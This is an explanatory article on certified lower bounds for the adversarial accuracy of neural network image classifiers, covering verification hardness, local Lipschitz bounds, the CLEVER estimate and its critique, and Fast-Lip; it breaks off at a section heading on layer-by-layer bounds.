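# Lower bounds on the adversarial accuracy of neural networks and their use as training objectives

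## Adversarial accuracy and what it means to bound it from below

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the prediction becomes wrong. A classifier's adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly when an adversary may change each one in any way within a stated limit.

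For most networks, nobody can measure adversarial accuracy exactly. Successful attacks give an upper bound, but a lower bound requires a proof about the network. The first computable lower bounds for trained networks date from 2017, when Hein and Andriushchenko derived one from local gradients and Peck and colleagues derived another layer by layer. Researchers have since turned many such bounds into training objectives.

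The changes can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph by moving every pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They explain this using a weighted sum of n inputs, whose weights have average size w. An adversary who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by εwn. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum shifts by about 10. Networks consist largely of such sums. A one-step attack based on this idea, with ε = 0.25, raised the error rate of one kind of network on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%.

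### Logits, margins and threat models

The scores are known as logits, and they come before the step that turns scores into probabilities. Write f_k(x) for the logit of class k at the input x, and y for the correct class. The margin over a rival class k is

m_k(x) = f_y(x) − f_k(x).

The network classifies x correctly when its smallest margin, m(x), is positive. A tie counts as an error.

A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For an input with two coordinates, the changes of ℓ∞ norm at most ε fill a square. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, which gives a disc, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, which gives a diamond. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing every one of them by 0.03 gives a change with ℓ∞ norm 0.03 but ℓ2 norm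 of about 1.7, so an accuracy reported "at 0.03" is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

The threat model is the set of changes that the adversary may make, usually all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Work on guarantees mostly assumes an adversary who knows the network's weights and architecture completely, as the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains. This cautious assumption makes a proof no harder, because a statement about every allowed change holds however the adversary chooses among them. A proof gives no protection outside its threat model, so a network with guarantees against small ℓ∞ changes may still fail on a slightly rotated image.

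### A network small enough to solve by hand

Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. The hidden units are ReLUs, the most common kind, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is "on" and outputs z if z is positive, and otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- logit of class A = h1 + 2
- logit of class B = h2

On the input (1, 0), whose correct class is A, both hidden units equal 1, the logits are 3 and 1, and the margin is 2.

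Now let an adversary add a to x1 and b to x2, each at most ε in size, which is an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The margin becomes

2 + ReLU(1 + a + b) − ReLU(1 + a − b).

The two quantities inside the ReLUs differ by 2b. Applying a ReLU to two numbers never widens the gap between them, so the margin is at least 2 − 2|b|, and hence at least 2 − 2ε. For ε ≤ 1, the adversary can reach this bound by leaving x1 unchanged and setting x2 to −ε, which gives h1 = 1 − ε and h2 = 1 + ε, so the smallest margin is 2 − 2ε. It reaches zero at ε = 1, at the point (1, −1), where both logits equal 2. No smaller change can alter the decision, so the exact radius at this input is 1.

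The argument was easy because we could see how the two units counteract each other, which is impossible in a network with thousands of units. Even the two-unit network is harder to analyze once ε exceeds 1/2, because each hidden unit can then be either on or off within the perturbation budget. Such a unit is called an unstable neuron, and unstable neurons are the main source of difficulty in what follows.

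### Accuracy between attack and proof

For n test inputs, the adversarial accuracy at budget ε is

A(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs x for which m(x + δ) > 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

At ε = 0 this is the clean accuracy. (One can also define it as a probability over the distribution that the data come from, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, do. A test set then gives an estimate.)

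A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the network's decision provably does not change. It may be smaller than the exact radius but never exceeds it. The certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε, so it is a lower bound on the adversarial accuracy. If an attack finds a change of size d that alters the network's decision, the exact radius is at most d, but a better attack might find a smaller change. The accuracy under attack, which is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, is therefore an upper bound on the adversarial accuracy.

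Ten invented inputs show how the two counts fit together.

| Input | Clean prediction | Certified radius | Smallest successful attack | Status at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.21 | 0.34 | proved |
| 2 | right | 0.15 | 0.19 | proved |
| 3 | right | 0.12 | 0.30 | proved |
| 4 | right | 0.11 | 0.16 | proved |
| 5 | right | 0.08 | 0.14 | open |
| 6 | right | 0.06 | 0.12 | open |
| 7 | right | 0.07 | 0.09 | broken |
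| 8 | right | 0.03 | 0.07 | broken |
| 9 | right | 0.02 | 0.04 | broken |
| 10 | wrong | 0.13 | 0 | wrong without any change |

The clean accuracy is 90%. At a budget of 0.10, four inputs have proofs and six survive the attack, so the adversarial accuracy is between 40% and 60%. The same columns give 70% to 80% at 0.05 and 10% to 20% at 0.20. The gap at 0.10 comes from inputs 5 and 6, which survive the attack but have no proof. A sharper proof might certify them, or a stronger attack might break them, but until then it is unknown whether they are robust.

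Input 10 has a larger certified radius than input 4 but adds nothing to the certified accuracy, because the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. Its certificate shows only that the decision is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the moment of use. Certified accuracy is measured on test data, whose labels are already known. On a new input in deployment, a user can be sure only that the decision is stable.

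The same paper stresses that a network may resist every change within the budget even when no available method can prove it. Its certified accuracy could then be close to zero, so a low certified accuracy is weak evidence of fragility.

### Bounds for one network and bounds for every classifier

"Lower bound" has a second meaning in this literature. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a lower bound on the error that any classifier must make on a given data distribution. This implies an upper bound on accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound. The paper's bound depends on the data and the threat model, not on any particular network.

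If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, the adversary can move both to the point halfway between them, and no classifier can label that point correctly for both. Given k images from each of two classes, let p be the number of pairs in the largest collection of such pairs in which no image appears twice. Every classifier then errs on at least p of the 2k images, and Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier errs on only p.

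They applied the method with ℓ2 changes to 2,000 images from each of two classes in three standard image datasets, and compared the lower bound on error with the error of adversarially trained networks under attack. The networks' error was above the bound, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ changes, the two classes were so well separated that the bound was of little interest. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derived further bounds of this type from the geometry of the classes. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to more than two classes.

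A ceiling of this sort can also apply to certified accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) puts it at 67.49% for CIFAR-10, when existing methods had reached 62.84%. That number calls for some caution because it depends on an estimate of how much the classes overlap, which nobody observes directly. The pair-counting method instead treats the sampled images as the whole distribution, so it may miss overlap that a larger sample would reveal.

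### Why exact computation is hard

The adversarial accuracy of a given network is a well-defined number, and for ReLU networks there is an obvious way to compute it. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard linear program quickly finds its smallest margin. We then repeat this for every on/off pattern. The example network has two hidden units, so it has at most four patterns. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300.

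*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that deciding which outputs a network can produce is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which no one knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The argument turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "p or q or not r". Each variable becomes an input with value 0 or 1. A clause whose alternatives have values q1, q2 and q3 becomes a small circuit that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which is 1 if any alternative is true and 0 otherwise. A last unit adds up the clauses. The sum can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for deciding which outputs a network can produce would also solve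 3-SAT fast.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the published proof. The original device for keeping real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between, and Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that works. They also showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output but becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty lies in determining which ReLUs are on and which are off. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks only four units wide, even when the verifier may ignore violations smaller than a fixed tolerance.

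Strictly speaking, NP-completeness describes the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) classifies as co-NP-complete. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. According to Li and colleagues, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius within a constant factor of the exact one unless P = NP.

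All these results concern the hardest network to verify that anyone could construct, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues were able to verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each because their program could leave most of the units unsplit. One can therefore try to train networks to be easy to verify.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

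A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a budget, and tries to prove that the network's decision is the same throughout the neighbourhood. It is sound if it never certifies an input for which an adversary could change the decision within the budget. Soundness makes certified accuracy a lower bound on adversarial accuracy. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample.

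An incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown". It typically replaces the exact set of outputs that each layer can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it, called a relaxation, and computes the smallest margin over that set. In the example network, a crude relaxation might let the adversary both lower x1 to make h1 small and raise x1 to make h2 large, which no real input can do. The resulting margin is lower than the true one, so a positive margin still proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive. Some verifiers are sound only probabilistically, with a small stated chance of certifying wrongly, such as 0.1%.

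In practice, complete verifiers often run out of time before they settle a problem. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on 90 benchmark problems about handwritten-digit networks, allowing six minutes per problem, in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026). The best verifier settled 47.

A mathematically sound verification method can still give wrong results when implemented in software. The same researchers built 225 problems whose robustness they could prove independently, and several verifiers reported counterexamples that cannot exist, mostly because of numerical tolerances. These false alarms only make a certified accuracy too low. A separate test on non-robust problems exposed a more serious bug, which led one popular verifier to certify networks that were not robust. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

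The same problem arises in the annual verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) notes that the true answer is generally unknown, and that rounding in computer arithmetic can change the result in either direction for cases very close to the decision boundary. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and −150 for an incorrect one. A published certified accuracy is therefore guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the code is correct. That assumption seems reasonable for well-tested tools, though somewhat less so for inputs whose distance from the decision boundary almost equals the perturbation budget.

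### From accuracy to a training loss

Accuracy is a count, and a count gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Networks train on a smoother quantity, the loss, and the usual choice is cross-entropy, which one can write in terms of the margins alone:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k)), with the sum over all rival classes k.

The loss decreases as the margins grow, so substituting lower bounds on the margins into the formula gives an upper bound on every loss that the adversary can cause. Evaluating the loss at a perturbed input that an attack has found gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) sets out both inequalities.

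In the example network at ε = 0.5, the true smallest margin is 1 and the worst-case loss is 0.31. An attack that reached only (1, −0.3) would give a margin of 1.4 and a loss of 0.22. A weak proof that the margin is at least 0.4 would give an upper bound of 0.51 on the loss. This overstates the worst-case loss but still certifies the input, because any upper bound below log 2 (about 0.69) means every margin is positive.

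Adversarial training works from the attack's side. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, a minimum over the network's weights θ of a maximum over the adversary's changes:

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

If training could drive this quantity close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one step in the direction of the gradient's signs finds the inner maximum exactly for a linear model with two classes, but for a deep network one can only search for it. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that increase the loss and moves the input back inside the budget whenever it leaves. They started from 100,000 random points around each of several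 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that searches of this type tend to end at similar values, but it does not exclude an isolated point with a much higher loss, as they acknowledge. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried, and both figures are upper bounds on adversarial accuracy.

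Certified training replaces the attack's loss with an upper bound computed from a proof. As long as the bound is sound, the true worst-case loss on the training data cannot exceed the value that the optimiser is reducing. However, part of that value comes from slack in the proof rather than from the network's vulnerability to attack. The optimiser can lower the bound by reducing either part, so it may change the network a great deal just to make the proof tighter.

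## Hein and Andriushchenko's bound from local gradients

A network's decision at an input can change only if one of its margins falls to zero, and the margin's gradient limits how fast it can fall. If the margin is 3 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, the decision cannot change within a distance of 1.5. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses this argument to prove a bound for every classifier whose logits have continuous gradients, then works out the bound for two families of classifier, one of which is neural networks with a single hidden layer.

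Take an input x that the classifier gets right, so that every margin m_k(x) is positive. Measure changes to the input in the ℓp norm, and let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. This pairs ℓ∞ changes with the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, ℓ2 changes with the ℓ2 norm, and ℓ1 changes with the ℓ∞ norm. Write L_k(R) for the largest value of ‖∇m_k(z)‖_q over all points z within distance R of x. The paper's Theorem 2.1 gives the certified radius

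α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over k of m_k(x) / L_k(R) }.

No perturbation smaller than α changes the decision, and one of size exactly α can at worst produce a tie. For a misclassified input, the same formula holds with the predicted class in place of the correct one.

### Proof

Walk in a straight line from x to x + δ. The margin changes along the way at a rate equal to the inner product of its gradient with δ, and adding up these changes gives

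m_k(x + δ) = m_k(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇m_k(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

Hölder's inequality limits each inner product: |⟨g, δ⟩| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p. For ℓ∞ changes this is the weighted-sum calculation of the previous section, with the gradient's entries as the weights. Applying the inequality at every point of the path gives

m_k(x + δ) ≥ m_k(x) − ‖δ‖_p ∫₀¹ ‖∇m_k(x + tδ)‖_q dt.

The integral depends on the direction that the adversary chooses. To remove that dependence, fix a radius R and consider only changes of norm at most R. The whole path then lies inside the ball of radius R around x, where the gradient norm never exceeds L_k(R), so

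m_k(x + δ) ≥ m_k(x) − L_k(R) ‖δ‖_p.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖_p < m_k(x) / L_k(R). We take the smallest quotient over all rival classes k to protect the decision against each of them. The argument covers only changes inside the ball, so the guarantee cannot exceed R.

Every choice of R gives a valid guarantee, so we can pick the best one. As R grows, L_k(R) never decreases, so the quotient never increases. The best R is the one that equals the smallest quotient, or comes as close to it as possible, and a binary search finds it.

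Two steps in the proof loosen the bound. Hölder's inequality is tight only when the adversary's change lines up with the gradient, and the maximum over the ball applies the largest gradient norm in the ball to the whole path. A network cannot increase the radius α just by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, because the margins and gradients grow by that factor too.

### Why the constant is local, and why it concerns differences

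The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can amplify a change in its input. It is global if it applies to all inputs and local if it applies only near one input. Hein and Andriushchenko call L_k(R) the local cross-Lipschitz constant, "cross" because it is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue for using a local Lipschitz constant because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. Its global Lipschitz constant depends only on the sharp transitions, so it is a poor measure of how the classifier behaves around an input in the middle of a flat region.

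Suppose a margin is 3 at some input, its slope is at most 1 within a distance of 2, and its slope can reach 10 further out. The global constant is 10, which certifies a radius of only 0.3. With R = 2, the local constant is 1 and the quotient is 3, which exceeds R, so the theorem certifies the full radius of 2. The exact radius could be as low as 2.1, because the margin is still at least 1 at distance 2 and can fall with a slope of 10 beyond it.

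The bound uses the gradient of the difference between the logits. Adding the constants of the two logits is also valid, but often gives a larger total and so a smaller certified radius. In the example network of the previous section, with ℓ∞ changes around (1, 0), the logit of class A has gradient (1, 1) and that of class B has gradient (1, −1). Each has ℓ1 norm 2, for a total of 4, so the margin of 2 certifies a radius of 0.5. The gradient of the difference is (0, 2), with norm 2, because changing x1 changes both logits by the same amount.

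To finish the calculation, we need the largest gradient norm in the ball. The margin's gradient is (1, 1) if only the first hidden unit is on, (−1, 1) if only the second is on, and zero if both are off. Its ℓ1 norm never exceeds 2, so the certified radius is 2/2 = 1, which is also the exact radius.

The bound is exact for linear classifiers. If the logit of class k is ⟨w_k, x⟩, the margin's gradient is the same vector v = w_y − w_k at every point, and some change δ achieves equality in Hölder's inequality. The radius is the smallest value of m_k(x) / ‖v‖_q over the rival classes. With v = (3, −1) and a margin of 0.6, it is 0.6/4 = 0.15 for ℓ∞ changes, about 0.19 for ℓ2 changes and 0.2 for ℓ1 changes. An ℓ∞ adversary reaches the boundary by lowering the first coordinate and raising the second, each by 0.15.

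This formula does not include the constraint that real images have pixel values between 0 and 1. Adding it means computing the maximum only over the part of the ball that contains valid images, which never lowers the guarantee.

### From smooth networks to ReLUs

The theorem requires continuous gradients, so it does not cover the example network, whose gradient jumps wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extended the guarantee to ReLU networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A straight line segment through the input space meets only finitely many switching points, and the margin changes linearly between them. Adding up these changes shows that the total change in the margin is at most the steepest slope times the length of the segment. The guarantee therefore needs only a number L such that |m_k(z) − m_k(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖_p for all points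 z and z′ in the ball.

Software can still compute the wrong slope at a switching point. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example of the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero because it sets the derivative of ReLU there to 0. They also prove that the networks in which this error can occur form a set of measure zero, so a network with randomly drawn weights is almost surely not one of them.

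### Computing the bound

The theorem reduces the problem to finding L_k(R), the maximum of a gradient norm over a ball, which is a hard optimisation problem for most classifiers. An upper bound on L_k(R) also gives a valid guarantee, but with a smaller radius. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such bounds for ℓ2 changes.

Their first case is a classifier with a Gaussian kernel, which scores an input by its distance from each of the training points x_r:

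f_k(x) = Σ_r a_kr exp(−γ‖x − x_r‖²).

The squared norm of the margin's gradient is then a sum over all pairs of training points. Each term contains an inner product ⟨z − x_r, z − x_s⟩ and two exponentials, and one can find the largest and smallest values of each factor over the ball with a formula. Writing z = x + h, for example, turns the inner product into

⟨x − x_r, x − x_s⟩ + ⟨h, 2x − x_r − x_s⟩ + ‖h‖²,

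which is largest when h has length R and points along 2x − x_r − x_s. Combining the extreme values term by term gives an upper bound on the whole sum. It is quite loose, because each pair of training points gets its own worst-case z, while a real adversary has to settle on one. It is also expensive. The 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, form 3.6 billion ordered pairs, and the authors computed guarantees only for the best-performing settings.

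The second case is a network with one hidden layer of softplus units. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, σ(z) = (1/a) log(1 + e^(az)), and the experiments used a = 10. Its slope σ′ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Let u_r be the weights leading into hidden unit r, and let v_r be the unit's output weight for the correct class minus its output weight for the rival class. Leaving out biases, the gradient satisfies

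‖∇m_k(z)‖² = Σ over pairs r, s of β_rs σ′(⟨u_r, z⟩) σ′(⟨u_s, z⟩), where β_rs = v_r v_s ⟨u_r, u_s⟩.

Within the ball, ⟨u_r, z⟩ differs from ⟨u_r, x⟩ by at most R‖u_r‖. Because σ′ is increasing, it takes its largest and smallest values at the ends of that range. We insert the largest values where β_rs is positive and the smallest where it is negative, sum the terms, and take the square root. Units whose σ′ stays near zero throughout the ball contribute almost nothing, so the local bound can be tighter than a global one.

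If we replace the ReLUs of the example network with softplus units, the bound on the gradient comes to just under 2 and the radius to about 1. The exact ℓ2 radius of the original network is 1. The mixed terms vanish in this example because the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. In a larger network the mixed terms do not vanish, and the bound may use a unit's largest slope in one pair and its smallest in another, although no single input can produce both.

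With 1,024 hidden units, as in the experiments, the sum has about a million terms. The method extends to more layers in principle. But the gradient of a deep network is a sum over paths from the input to the output, and the bound has to treat almost every path separately. Adding a second hidden layer of the same width raises the number of paths from about a thousand to about a million, and the number of pairs of paths to about 10^12.

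### How much the local constant gains

A global constant takes much less computation. For a network with one hidden layer, it is at most ‖v‖ times the largest factor by which the input weights can stretch a vector, and one can compute this bound once and reuse it for every input. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the two guarantees on test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average ratio of the global guarantee to the local one for networks trained in four ways.

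| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Penalty on the cross-Lipschitz gradients | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global guarantee was smaller than the local one in every case, ranging from about an eighth to about two-thirds of it. These ratios do not isolate the effect of locality, because both guarantees rest on upper bounds rather than the true constants. Multiplying two norms overestimates even the global constant, so part of the difference may come from that overestimate.

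The authors conclude that global constants will be too coarse for deep networks, where the overestimates multiply from layer to layer. Their own method did not reach deep networks either. They also trained a 32-layer residual network, a type of deep network with shortcuts between layers, but could report only upper bounds from attacks for it. They call tight lower bounds for deep networks a "major open problem". (Global constants have since made a comeback, in networks built to keep them small. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate for such networks follows from the same quotient of margin and gradient.)

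### Estimating the constant by sampling

Computing the gradient of a deep network at one point takes only a single run of backpropagation, but finding the gradient's maximum norm over a ball is difficult. Weng and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the maximum from random samples, and named the result CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

The largest of a set of sampled gradient norms is normally below the true maximum, by an unknown amount. CLEVER tries to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of a large number of independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably shifted and scaled, settles down at all, it approaches one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end-point a, and the probability that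 the maximum is at most y is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

Gradient norms of a Lipschitz function have a finite upper limit, so Weng and colleagues fit this family and take the end-point as the Lipschitz constant. For each image and each rival class, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R = 5 around the image, compute the gradient norm of the margin at each, and keep the largest.
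2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, and read off its end-point â.
4. Report the score min(m_k(x)/â, R).

The score against all rival classes is the smallest of these numbers. One batch of 1,024 points took 2.9 to 8.9 seconds on a single graphics card for three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A full run of 500 batches would take 24 to 74 minutes for each image and rival class, but 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores. Certified methods of the time could not handle networks this large.

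The reverse Weibull distribution seemed to fit well, since a standard statistical test failed to reject it for at least 93% of the images on every network tested. But the test compares the curve only with the sampled maxima, so it cannot detect a steep region that no sample has entered. According to the paper's appendix, the gradient of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, and the probability of drawing each value equals the share of the ball's volume on which it occurs. The steepest region may occupy a tiny share, so the samples may miss it. With enough samples, the maximum also settles on a single number, so these networks do not strictly meet the extreme value theorem's condition of a non-trivial limit. A smooth curve may still be a decent approximation when there are a huge number of regions, but nobody has shown how large the error can be.

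An attack can reveal scores that are too high, because a valid lower bound cannot exceed the size of a successful adversarial change. Weng and colleagues ran this check with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, at most 4% of the ℓ2 scores exceeded the size of the change the attack found. On Inception-v3, between 15% and 25% did, depending on the target class, though they describe the excess as fairly small.

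The excess was sometimes large. For a one-hidden-layer softplus network on CIFAR-10, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.599, while the average successful change was only 0.262. Hein and Andriushchenko's method can certify networks of exactly this type, so the estimate was wrong in a case where a real bound was available.

### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and constructed a network on which the estimate fails completely. The construction starts with any fragile network g and adds a staircase function in front of it, which rounds each input coordinate up to the next multiple of 1/255. The combined network behaves almost exactly like g, because images usually have only 256 brightness levels. But the staircase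 is flat except at its jumps, which a random point almost surely misses. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the estimated constant is also zero and the network gets the highest possible score.

CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp to make it Lipschitz continuous. The ramps can be so narrow that samples almost never land on them. On a CIFAR-10 image, the 512,000 samples of a full run contain about 1.6 billion coordinates. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, the chance that even one coordinate falls on a ramp is about 0.2%. Theorem 2.1 still holds for this network, but the slope on the ramps is a trillion, so the true Lipschitz constant is enormous and the certified radius is too close to zero to be useful.

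Goodfellow's second argument was that computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so every function they evaluate is a step function with tiny steps, which is not Lipschitz continuous unless it is constant. Some units can also saturate until their gradients round to zero. The user would get no warning and could not tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

The notes in the *CLEVER* code repository, kept by huanzhang12, reject all these comments as "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper". They say that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know what their network contains. They also point out that software computes gradients by applying the rules of calculus to the network's formula, rather than by comparing outputs at neighbouring points, so ordinary rounding does not turn gradients into zeros.

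Their longer reply is *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). If a layer such as a staircase function hides the gradient but leaves its input nearly unchanged, they skip that layer when computing gradients, as attackers already did against defences of this kind. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network, adding either JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits per colour. Neither step inflated the corrected scores, whose averages fell by 19% to 28% and all stayed below the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

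The reply to Goodfellow seems to be right about rounding, at least for networks whose units do not saturate. Its trick also handles the staircase if the user knows it is there. But Goodfellow had already granted that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates to a user who knows what is hiding the gradient and can remove it. He objected that a good score does not show whether anything is hiding the gradient, and the reply does not address this. Counting the inputs whose CLEVER score exceeds the budget therefore does not give a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, so the count cannot serve as certified accuracy.

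The same reply contains a second theorem, for networks with smooth units such as tanh. It uses the norm b of the gradient at the input and a limit a on how fast the gradient can change nearby. For an ℓ2 change δ, the margin is at least m − b‖δ‖ − (a/2)‖δ‖², which stays positive up to a distance of (−b + √(b² + 2am))/a. The theorem is sound, but a was again estimated by sampling, so these scores are not certificates either.

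### Certified constants for deeper networks

Some of the same researchers soon produced a certified alternative. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes CLEVER as an estimate "without certificates" and introduces Fast-Lip, which computes a true upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of a deep ReLU network. Fast-Lip first works out which units must stay on, must stay off or might switch within the ball. The gradient depends on the input only through these states, so Fast-Lip bounds each entry of the gradient by assuming that every unit that might switch takes whichever state is worse.

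In the example network, both hidden units become unstable once the ℓ∞ radius exceeds 1/2. The margin's gradient is then s1(1, 1) − s2(1, −1), where s1 and s2 are each 0 or 1. Its first entry has absolute value at most 1 and its second at most 2, so its ℓ1 norm is at most 3 and the certified radius is 2/3. The exact radius is 1. The certified radius is a third smaller because the bound adds the two entries' maximum absolute values, which can't occur together, since the first requires exactly one unit to be on and the second requires both.

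Jordan and Dimakis made it possible to measure such losses on small networks by encoding the gradient calculation as a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and solving it exactly. The table shows the errors of several methods in estimating the local constant, for networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s and networks trained on synthetic data.

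| Method | Type of result | Error, 1s and 7s | Error, synthetic data | Time, 1s and 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound on the constant | −42% | −33% | 0.33 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| Mixed-integer program | exact | 0% | 0% | 69 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound on the constant | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound on the constant | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |

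Only an exact value or an upper bound on the constant gives a certificate. An estimate that is 37% too low makes the radius 59% larger than the theorem justifies. On the digits, fitting an extreme value distribution, as CLEVER does, improved the estimate by only five percentage points over taking the largest sample. On the synthetic data CLEVER's estimate was too high, so a fixed safety factor that corrects its usual underestimate would not work everywhere. Fast-Lip was about 10,000 times faster than CLEVER on the digits and gave a valid upper bound, although on the synthetic data its bound was nearly five times the true constant.

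These networks had three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units at most, and the exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of 3-SAT, no polynomial-time method can approximate the local constant for ℓ1 or ℓ∞ changes even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. A fast method can therefore be sound on every network, but its bounds will be loose on some of them.

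Later work extended both the exact and the fast approach. *LipBaB* (2021) computes exact local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks for any ℓp norm. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) derives upper bounds that are fast enough to compute for AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers. The method tracks the units that are off in each layer, and it produced the largest certified radii then known for networks of that size.

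## Peck and colleagues' layer-by-layer bound

Hein and Andriushchenko's formula for neural networks covers only one hidden layer, because it bounds the gradient of the whole network at once. Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017), in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, work through the network one layer at a time. They start with the smallest change at the output that would alter the decision, and calculate how small a change to the last layer's input could have caused it. They repeat this for each earlier layer until they reach the image, where the result is a certified radius.

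Weng and colleagues, in their paper on Fast-Lip, trace the idea of multiplying limits on the separate layers to Szegedy and colleagues, who had computed a product of the layers' matrix norms in 2013. Peck and colleagues worked out bounds for the common layers of an image classifier, including convolutions and pooling, and showed how to pass the result from each layer to the one before.

### A rule for each type of layer

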